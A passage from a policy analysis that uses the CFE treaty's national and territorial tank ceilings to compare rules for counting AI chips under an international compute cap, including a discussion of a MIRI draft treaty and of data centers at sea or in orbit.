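The 1990 treaty gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact the same limits in five categories of weapons, according to the official text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). It also barred any single state from holding more than about a third of all the weapons allowed. The state limits in the table come from the University of Oslo's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990).

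| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one state |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The members of each alliance divided its limit among themselves, and each state announced a maximum for its own weapons. Once they had allocated the whole limit, a state could raise its maximum only if another member lowered its own.

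The treaty also limited weapons by location, using nested zones with tighter limits toward the old border between the alliances, because it aimed to prevent surprise attacks. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks in the whole area, but only 15,300 in a zone that left out the area's northern and southern edges. In a smaller zone, which also left out Spain, Portugal and the interior of European Russia, each could have 10,300 tanks in active units. The innermost zone covered Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. No country had its own ceiling on the weapons on its soil, so NATO could gather its whole allowance for the innermost zone in Germany if West European governments agreed.

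These limits soon stopped matching the alliances. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, 16 months before the treaty formally entered into force, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. But the treaty defined its two groups by alliance treaties signed decades earlier, so Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic stayed in the eastern group after joining NATO in March 1999. Under the ceilings agreed that year, the three could hold 3,522 tanks, none of which would have counted toward NATO's 20,000. NATO could thus exceed its cap by gaining members, much as a country under an owner rule could exceed its cap if a foreign chip owner moved its headquarters there.

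The zones also caused trouble. When the limits became binding in November 1995, Russia met its overall ceilings but had too many weapons in the "flank zone", which included the Caucasus, according to the reference article *CFE Treaty*. Russia wanted its forces there, and the other parties responded largely by shrinking the zone. In May 1996 the parties removed four Russian areas from it, so that Russia could meet the original numbers in what remained.

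### A ceiling for the owner and another for the host

The White House's *Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1999) called the old design an "obsolete bloc-to-bloc structure". The parties signed its replacement in Istanbul on November 19, 1999. The text, the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), set two kinds of ceiling:

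- **National ceiling.** This limited the weapons that a state owned in the treaty area, in all five categories.
- **Territorial ceiling.** This limited the tanks, armored vehicles and artillery on a state's soil, whoever owned them.

Aircraft and helicopters had only national ceilings, probably because they can change bases within hours, so a count by location would quickly go out of date. A state's national ceiling could not exceed its territorial ceiling. A state that used its full national allowance could still host foreign forces up to the difference between the two ceilings.

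| State | National ceiling for tanks | Territorial ceiling for tanks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Italy | 1,267 | 1,642 | 375 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
| United States | 1,812 | None, as it has no territory in the area | – |

Suppose Germany owned 3,000 tanks, all of them at home, and the United States kept 1,000 there. The American tanks would count toward the US national ceiling of 1,812, and the German tanks toward Germany's national ceiling of 3,444. All 4,000 would also count toward Germany's territorial ceiling. The United States could then bring in 704 more tanks before reaching that territorial ceiling. Its national ceiling would still allow it another 108, but it would have to station them in another country, such as Italy.

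Poland had no gap between its two ceilings. If it owned its full 1,730 tanks, it would have had to give up one or send one abroad for each American tank it permanently hosted. Only seven countries had a gap for tanks, all of them in Western Europe. The Czech Republic promised to lower both its ceilings from 957 tanks to 795 by 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Final Act of CFE*. These limits were a large part of the agreement's value to Russia, which worried about NATO forces moving closer to its border.

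### Which moves the ceilings blocked

The table shows whether several changes would have been allowed under each ceiling alone and under both. Latvia appears because it wasn't a party to the treaty.

| Change | National ceilings alone | Territorial ceilings alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US, already at its national ceiling, sends another tank to Italy, which has room | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
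| The US, below its national ceiling, sends another tank to Germany, which is full | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| The US moves a tank from Germany to Italy, which has room | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The US gives a tank in Germany to the German army, which has room | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The US moves a tank from Germany to Latvia | Allowed, and the tank no longer counts | Allowed, and the tank no longer counts | Allowed, and the tank no longer counts |

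If the treaty had set only national ceilings, allies could have massed their forces in one country. Germany would have held 7,325 tanks instead of 4,704 if France, Britain and the United States had each added their full allowances to Germany's. If there had been only territorial ceilings, one ally could have filled all seven gaps in Western Europe, which total 2,532 tanks, or 720 more than the United States could own in the area.

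Under the two ceilings, if the United States gave Germany a tank already stationed there, the US national count would fall and the United States could bring in a replacement. But the old tank would still count toward the limit for Germany, so the replacement would need room under that limit or another host country's. Likewise, the company in the worked example could escape a dual count only by changing both a chip's owner and its site.

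The treaty's national ceilings covered only weapons on the parties' territory between the Atlantic and the Urals, so moving a tank out of that area removed it from both the owner's count and the host's. An American tank in Texas or a Russian one in Siberia counted toward neither. In the months before it signed the treaty in 1990, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits wouldn't apply. An owner rule for chips, by contrast, would normally apply worldwide.

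### Consent, transfers and temporary deployments

Under the 1999 agreement, a state could keep weapons in another member's territory only in line with international law, with the host's explicit advance consent, or under a UN Security Council resolution. A host could let another state use part of its unused allowance, but it couldn't promise the same part twice, and it had to tell every other party how many weapons it had authorized, for which state, and for how long.

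States could also transfer part of their ceilings to one another. An increase in one state's ceiling required an equal cut in another's, with 90 days' notice to all parties. A cut made outside such a transfer didn't entitle any other state to raise its ceiling. In any five-year period, a state could raise its tank ceiling by 40 or by 20%, whichever was greater, but never by more than 150 without the consent of all the other parties. Germany could therefore have lowered its territorial ceiling by 150 tanks and let Poland raise its own from 1,730 to 1,880, which would have made room there for 150 American tanks. Under the 1990 rules, Germany and Poland couldn't have made this trade because they belonged to different groups.

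In at least one such transfer, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia gave up entitlements to 385 weapons in favor of Kazakhstan, which had none. That figure matches the total of Kazakhstan's new national ceilings, which include 50 tanks.

The agreement made exceptions for temporary deployments. A host could exceed its territorial ceiling by up to 153 tanks, and most hosts outside the old flank zone could exceed it by up to 459 in "exceptional circumstances". Poland could temporarily have held 2,189 tanks. Norway, a flank state with a ceiling of 170, could have held 323. If a deployment put a host more than 153 tanks over its ceiling, the parties had to meet within a week, and the host and the visiting state had to explain the deployment. A military exercise that kept a country above its ceiling for more than 42 days became a temporary deployment, but no article set a deadline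 for ending a temporary deployment.

Every three months, each state had to list its own tanks by the country where they stood, and each host had to list all the tanks on its soil, including foreign ones. If the United States reported 1,000 tanks in Germany and Germany reported 1,100 American ones, every other party could see that one of the reports was wrong. Changes of 30 or more tanks in a country required a notice within five working days.

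Inspectors could check these reports on site. When a country exceeded its territorial ceiling by 153 tanks or fewer, it had to accept one inspection from the 30th day onward, another from the 90th, a third from the 180th, and one more for every 90 days after that. A larger excess moved the first inspection up to the 27th day. The inspection team couldn't include anyone from the host country or from the states with forces there. It could spend up to 72 hours in the area it chose.

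The agreement also required some state to account for and control each weapon in the area that was subject to limits. If a government lost control of tanks, for instance to an armed group, it was still bound by its obligations, and any other party to the agreement could raise the matter.

### Why the agreement never took effect

The revision needed ratification by all 30 parties, so any one of them could block it. A dispute over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova stopped it. Russia had made commitments at Istanbul about withdrawing forces from both countries, and NATO members refused to ratify the revision until Russia kept those commitments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). Russia rejected the link between ratification and the withdrawals.

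Each side could find support in the text. The preamble only takes note of the Istanbul commitments, and the article on entry into force doesn't mention them. But the agreement also requires the host country's consent for foreign forces, and NATO members had reason to doubt that Russia would respect that requirement. By August 2006, only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had ratified the agreement.

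The old limits on groups and zones therefore stayed in force. In 1999 an American fact sheet reprinted by the Acronym Institute had warned that without the revision the treaty "would atrophy". On July 14, 2007, Russia announced that it would suspend its obligations after 150 days, according to a later note in NTI's copy of the treaty (1990). Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports that in 2015 Russia stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group, where the parties settled disputes about the treaty, and that it formally withdrew on November 7, 2023.

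NATO members announced the same day that it would be "unsustainable" for them to abide by the treaty while Russia did not, according to Interfax's *NATO countries suspend operation of CFE Treaty*. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, Sullivan (2023) said that Russia's withdrawal and its war on Ukraine were a fundamental change of circumstances that justified suspending American obligations from December 7. In *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*, Giveh and Kimball (2023) describe the members' decision as a suspension rather than a withdrawal, which leaves them free to resume participating.

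### Flaws in the counting and causes in politics

Most of this history has little to do with how the parties counted tanks. A different counting rule wouldn't have removed Russian troops from Moldova, where both ceilings stood at 210 tanks, because the quarrel was over Moldova's consent. No counting rule could have saved the treaty after Russia invaded another party. The requirement for unanimous ratification did more damage than the ceilings, because it let a dispute about two small countries hold up the limits for thirty countries.

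The most serious weakness of the counting rules was that they didn't cover territory outside the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004 but never joined the treaty. Russia's lower house of parliament called their territories "grey areas" where NATO might station troops and weapons, in a statement recorded by the Dutch government, which keeps the treaty's official documents. The 1999 agreement would have let the three countries apply to join, so the failure to ratify it kept them outside the treaty. A cap on chips would have the same problem with countries that didn't join.

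Temporary deployments were another weakness, because a state willing to accept regular inspections and keep filing notices could have left a "temporary" force in place for years. This is a judgment about the text, since the agreement never governed any deployment.

The 1999 ceilings also constrained NATO very little. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States cut its limits from 13,088 weapons to 7,582 but held only 3,465 in the area at the start of 1999. It was using less than half its allowance, so permission to hold one more weapon would have gained it almost nothing. The treaty therefore provides no evidence of how states would behave under tight limits by both owner and host. The closest test of a tight location limit is the flank zone in 1995, where Russia exceeded the limit until the parties relaxed it.

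### Where chips differ from tanks

A tank's location matters because a tank in Poland can reach Russia's border sooner than one in Spain. The territorial ceilings addressed this directly. But a chip can train a model for a customer on another continent, so limiting the chips in one country does much less to limit who benefits from them.

The treaty did not need to count tanks by user, because an army has to put crews inside its tanks and cannot operate them from another continent. Chips can be used remotely, and neither a national nor a territorial ceiling would count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad toward China's limit.

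Tanks also earn no profit. No company had a reason to fill Germany's gap of 1,260 tanks, and governments with shrinking defense budgets left most of their places empty. Under a cap on chips, companies would look for every unused allowance and could reach it through leases and joint ventures, which armies rarely use.

Finally, AI chips are much harder to count than tanks. The 1999 national ceilings for tanks add up to 35,574, and an inspector can recognize a tank by looking at it. AI chips number in the millions, and most are inside locked buildings. The treaty counted every tank as one, whatever its quality, but a cap on computing capacity would require inspectors to know which chips a building holds as well as how many.

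## Which counting rules would discourage relocation

Under a host rule, a company gains by building abroad but not by selling its chips, and under an owner rule the reverse is true. Other designs remove more of these gains but need more records or more cooperation between governments. None of these rules can count chips that a company from a non-member country makes and installs at home, so whether a cap works also depends on who can buy chips.

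### Three more designs

Besides the host rule, the owner rule, the user rule and the dual count, negotiators could consider three less familiar designs.

An owner rule with a host fallback would count chips toward the owner's country if that country is a member, and toward the host country if it isn't. Without the fallback, a company from N could install a million chips in A and no member's count would rise. In the worked example, suppose A's companies sell 1 million of their 10 million chips to a company from N and leave them in A. A's count would fall to 9 million under the plain owner rule but stay at 10 million with the fallback.

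Under an exporter's account, a chip would stay in the exporting member's count until another member accepted it. Between members, this works like a host rule. If member A ships 100,000 chips to member B, they leave A's count on the day B's government accepts them. If A ships them to non-member N, they stay in A's count, because N has no account to receive them.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, contains a similar provision. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. But since January 1993, according to the text published by the UN Environment Programme, countries haven't been allowed to subtract exports to non-members. If a country made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30, its consumption would be 90 tonnes if all the exports went to members, but 100 if 10 tonnes of them went to a non-member. Nuclear law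 has a related principle. According to a summary by EU Monitor, a state must protect nuclear material even during international transport, until it has properly handed over that responsibility.

Under an exporter's account, a new chip would first be counted under the place that manufactured it. That would usually be Taiwan, where TSMC has about 90% of the market for the advanced processors inside AI chips, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Taiwan isn't a party to the main nuclear treaty, but it accepts international nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Nobody could confirm that a chip in N had worn out, so the chip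 treaty would also need to set a date for removing exported chips from the account. It could remove them after six years, the upper end of a chip's useful life.

Under a joint ceiling, a group of allies would share one cap on all the chips in their territories. The 1990 limits on NATO's tanks worked roughly this way. The Montreal Protocol also lets some countries meet their limits jointly if their combined total stays within the required level, and the text in the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024) extends this option to a newer group of chemicals. A joint ceiling removes the gain from moving between allies only if companies can use the shared allowance anywhere in the group. If the governments divide it among themselves, as NATO's members did, a company can again gain by moving from a country that has used up its share to one that has not.

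### What a company could still gain

The table considers a company from A when A has reached its cap and B still has room. It shows whether each step would save the company part of the shadow price. "Sell" means selling chips to a foreign company and leasing them back. Asterisks mark designs created for this comparison; the others have close precedents in taxation, arms control or export rules.

| Design | Move chips to N | Move chips to B | Bring chips home from B | Sell chips but leave them in A | Rent foreign-owned chips abroad |
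|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host rule | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Owner rule | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| User rule | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dual count | No | No | Once B is full | No | Yes |
| Owner rule with host fallback* | No | No | No | Only to a buyer from B | Yes |
| Exporter's account* | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, in B |
| Joint ceiling, counted by host | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, in N |

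The user rule leaves this company no gain at all, though a cloud company could still gain by finding foreign tenants.

Only the dual count rewards a company for bringing its chips home, but switching from counting by host country to counting by owner would remove one reason to keep them abroad.

The host fallback also deals with companies that change nationality. If every company from A moved its headquarters to N and left its chips in place, A's count would fall from 10 million to zero under the owner rule. Under the fallback, A would still count the 8 million chips on its soil, and B's count would rise from 1 million to 2.5 million. A's government would have less reason to welcome the departures, and B's would have a reason to object. This seems the best of the seven designs for a treaty when non-members are the main concern. Its weakness is that a company can still sell its chips to an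 ally's company, or move its headquarters to an ally with room under its limit.

Renting remains possible under six of the designs. It does less harm when the rented chips already count toward a member's cap. A treaty could also apply a user test to large tenants only, as the American remote-access rule does.

### Objections and replies

Under a dual count, the members' combined totals can exceed the number of chips that exist, as in the worked example. That makes the sum a misleading measure of computing power, but a cap applies to each country's total separately, and negotiators can allow for the overlap when they set it. B's cap would have to be 2.5 million instead of 1 million just to cover the chips already there. Separate ceilings for owning and hosting, like those in the 1999 agreement on conventional forces, would avoid adding the two together, but A's companies could still compete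 with B's for space under B's hosting ceiling.

Poorer countries could lose investment under any rule that counts foreign-owned chips against the host's allowance, because many of them rely on foreign partners. Richardson and colleagues found that 537 of their 775 data center projects involved another country's government or companies. Comparing American and Chinese operators, they found recorded investments by only American companies in 26 countries, by only Chinese companies in 8, and by both in 5. An owner rule would be better for these hosts, although an American company short of permits might still reserve them for its most profitable sites.

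Negotiators could also give every host country a minimum chip allowance, which it could use or lease to another member. At a shadow price of $500 per chip per year, a country could earn up to $50 million a year by leasing out unused room for 100,000 chips. That money would go to the government, however, and wouldn't replace the jobs and skills that a data center brings. Nobody appears to have estimated how much investment poorer hosts would lose under each rule.

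Ownership is harder to verify than location. Richardson and colleagues could assign every project to a country but found no operator for 53% of them. However, they had only public sources, while inspectors could demand purchase records and contracts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes an international registry of AI chips among the tools governments could use. Such a registry could record each chip's owner as well as its location. The treaty could also count every chip toward its host country until another member accepts that one of its own companies owns the chip. Hosts would then have a strong reason to find out who owned the chips on their territory.

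Allies might bargain over the spare room under their chip limits. Suppose the shadow price is $1,000 in A and zero in B. Under a host rule, a company that moves a chip to B gains $1,000 and gives up $500 in profit. B's government could demand almost all of the remaining $500 as a fee, or ask for a new power station instead. The fee on a million chips would come to nearly $500 million a year.

Open trading wouldn't end such bargaining, but it would make the terms public and keep the members' total within the sum of their caps. The Montreal Protocol lets one country transfer part of its production allowance to another if their combined production stays within the limits. Both must report the terms to the treaty's secretariat, according to the text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI. Setting B's cap close to the number of chips it already hosts would leave B less unused allowance to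 sell.

A user rule could expose confidential records. Sastry and colleagues warn that governing computing power can leak sensitive commercial and strategic information, and a cloud company's contracts could show a rival how fast a developer is growing. However, inspectors would need to know only a customer's ultimate parent, the number of chips and the dates, not what the customer runs. If a Chinese company rented 10,000 chips for half a year, the report would add 5,000 to China's average for that year. Cloud companies could publish totals by country and let auditors check a sample of contracts. Even a national total can reveal confidential information when a country has only one large customer, so the published figures might have to combine several sites.

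### A non-member's companies at home

Suppose a company from N buys a million chips and installs them in N. Six of the seven designs leave every member's count unchanged. The seventh, the exporter's account, adds the chips to the count of the member that sold them, which limits such sales. But if N makes the chips itself, no design counts them, because N never accepted a cap and no member owns, hosts, uses or exports them.

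Members can respond by restricting what N can buy. The contents list of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) includes an article on trade with non-members, separate from the articles that limit each chemical. Nuclear suppliers have an understanding, recorded by the United Nations (2000), that exports to states that have no nuclear weapons and are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty must be under IAEA inspection. The buyer may not pass nuclear material on to another such state unless that state also accepts inspection of it. Similar conditions for chips would let N buy some, provided inspectors could see them.

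*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would promise not to use their most advanced chips for excessively risky training runs, and countries that did not join would have restricted access to those chips.

The supply chain makes such restrictions more practical for chips than for most goods. Scher and colleagues write that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that two or three companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need. They also note that China has a growing supply chain of its own. If China stayed out of the treaty, the restrictions would slow it but could hardly stop it from adding chips.

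### The draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the treaty. The draft does not cap the number of chips a country may hold, but it regulates where chips can be and who can have them.

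Article V requires each member to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents "within their jurisdiction" in facilities it has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have 120 days to find, list and consolidate these clusters, and would then have to update the list at least every 90 days.

The draft doesn't define jurisdiction. If the word means territory, Malaysia has to declare an American company's chips in Johor. If it also covers a state's own companies abroad, the United States has to declare them too. Most of the practical provisions suggest that it means territory. Inspectors must be able to visit the facilities, and a member that withdraws must remove its clusters from "its territory". But Article I forbids the development of superintelligence within members' "borders and jurisdictions", and "jurisdictions" would add nothing if it meant the same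 as "borders".

The difference matters most for chips that a company from a member country already owns in a non-member country. Under the territorial reading, no member has to declare them. The draft's register lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of chips, but not their owners. If negotiators later added a cap, they could apply a host rule using the register alone, but they would need ownership data to apply an owner rule.

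#### Moving between members

Since the training limits are the same in every member country, a company couldn't get a higher limit by moving between them. It would have to give 14 days' notice of any chip transfer and wait for approval from the coalition's technical body, whose decisions the United States and China could each veto. The draft presumes approval for transfers between members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version posted on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required only notice and a chance for inspectors to watch.

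The newer draft also lets the coalition's council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips. Such a limit would make new chips scarcer everywhere, so unlike a national cap, it would give companies no reason to prefer one member country to another.

Other parts of the draft would still influence the choice of site. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if their owners added the necessary security and monitoring. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of larger facilities, though their owners would still own the chips and use them remotely. This would favor countries that already have large data centers. A country with only small clusters might have to build a large facility or send its chips abroad. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using tax incentives to encourage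 small owners to share large sites, because fewer sites are easier to track.

Inspection rules would also affect where companies build. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, so a company with secrets to protect might prefer a site that its government classifies as sensitive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because verification there could be much harder. But the draft also requires owners to switch chips off if inspectors can't verify how they are used, which would discourage companies from building in countries that obstruct inspectors.

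A host's reliability would also matter more. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to send every covered cluster on its territory to a place the council approved, or make it permanently unusable. The text makes no exception for foreign owners, so an American company would risk losing its Malaysian data center if Malaysia left. Relocation could also become part of enforcement. Scher and colleagues mention deliberately putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if a member withdrew.

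#### Hiding chips or taking them to a non-member

Small clusters would be the easiest to hide. Notes on the earlier version by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describe data centers with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably easy. The notes list sites with 1,000 chips as uncertain and those with fewer than 100 as likely to be quite difficult. An owner could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a million H100s into 62,500 groups of 16. The draft prohibits splitting clusters for this purpose and counts chips at different sites as one cluster if they work together, but inspectors would have to find the clusters to enforce either rule.

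Article VI requires members to refuse, by default, to sell or transfer AI chips to non-members or to "entities outside a Party State". That removes most of the gain from building in a non-member country. The draft also allows members to sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, attack facilities there if they have credible evidence of work toward superintelligence. Even a small risk of this could affect where a company builds. A 2% yearly chance of losing an H100 bought for $31,000 would cost its owner about $620 a year on average.

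Companies from non-member countries could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor how the chips are used. This would discourage relocation by bringing those companies' business to data centers in member countries. Scher and colleagues say a stricter version of the treaty could ban such rentals. A ban would put more pressure on non-members to join but would also give them more reason to make their own chips.

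### What restricted supply does to the thresholds

Suppose, in the worked example, that denying chips to N makes them harder to buy and maintain there, and the yearly profit on each chip falls by $1,500, from $3,800 to $2,300. A $7,500 markup on a smuggled chip used for five years could cause this drop. That markup is about a quarter of the 2025 price of an H100.

Under the host rule, the company from A now moves to N only when *p* exceeds $5,000 − $2,300 = $2,700, instead of $1,200. Under the dual count with B closed, the threshold rises by the same amount, from $1,800 to $3,300. The table gives the lowest *p* at which the company would move or sell its chips. It assumes that A exports any chips that go to N and that the company uses its own chips.

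| Design | B has room | B closed, N supplied freely | B closed, supply to N restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host rule | $500 | $1,200 | $2,700 |
| Owner rule | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| User rule | None | None | None |
| Dual count | $1,100 | $1,800 | $3,300 |
| Owner rule with host fallback* | $600 | $1,800 | $3,300 |
| Exporter's account* | $500 | None | None |
| Joint ceiling, counted by host | $1,200 | $1,200 | $2,700 |

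"None" means neither moving nor selling the chips would help. For the joint ceiling, the first column assumes N is supplied freely, and *p* is the price of permission anywhere in the group.

Restricting shipments to N leaves the owner rule's threshold at $600, because the company can sell the chips to an owner from N and keep using them in A. Members would also have to restrict the sale of ownership. The draft treaty's phrase "entities outside a Party State" covers a buyer based in N, but perhaps not its subsidiary in A. A test based on the buyer's ultimate parent, like the American one of 2023, would stop the subsidiary's purchase. With B closed as well, the company could then escape the owner rule only by changing its own nationality.

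Restricting supply to N also lets A tighten its cap further before chips leave for N. Under the host rule with B closed, *p* could rise to $2,700 a year, or about 31 cents per hour of use, before the company moved. This threshold depends on enforcement. If smugglers became more efficient and the loss of profit in N shrank from $1,500 to $500, the threshold would fall to $1,700. Restricting supply to N does not discourage moves to B.

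### Data centers in orbit and on the high seas

A satellite or a ship on the high seas is outside every country's territory, so a host rule would need a substitute for the host country, most likely the country of registration. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. A ship on the high seas is normally under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. Chips on a satellite would therefore probably count toward the country that registered it, and chips on a ship toward its flag country.

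Most offshore sites closer to land would have a host country. A country's territory extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast, and it has jurisdiction over artificial islands and many other structures up to 200 nautical miles out. Microsoft's experimental underwater data center off the Orkney Islands, for example, was in British waters.

Shipowners can choose their registry fairly freely, and many register in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, whatever their own nationality. If one of those countries stayed outside the caps, the owner of a floating data center could escape a host rule by changing its flag, without moving any chips. Under an owner rule or a dual count, the chips would still count toward the owner's country.

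Companies have less choice over where to register a satellite, because only a launching state can register one. A launching state is one that launches the satellite or arranges the launch, or whose territory or facilities the launch uses. If a company from A launches from A's soil, A has a claim to register the satellite and can make registration a condition of the launch license. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, far below the 16 that would bring a cluster under the draft treaty. Several satellites working together could exceed the threshold, because the draft treats chips that share workloads as one cluster.

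Data centers at sea or in orbit would be harder to inspect than to assign to an account. The draft's example of adequate access is that inspectors can reach every cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. A boat traveling at 20 knots covers 240 nautical miles in that time, so inspectors could reach a ship just outside the 200-mile zone but not one in the middle of the Pacific. They couldn't visit a satellite. They could examine its chips before launch and monitor them remotely afterwards, but Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass current remote monitoring.

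Parts of the text also assume that every site is inside a country. The earlier version requires the nation "in which the site is present" to admit inspectors within 24 hours, which leaves nobody responsible for a ship on the high seas. A member that withdrew would have to remove clusters from its territory, but not from its satellites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as a model for inspections, more broadly covers a member's territory and "any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that member, which would include ships and satellites on its registry.

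The treaty could treat the launch of a satellite registered in a non-member country as an export. Chips launched from Florida would then stay in the American count until another member accepted them or the satellite burned up in the atmosphere.
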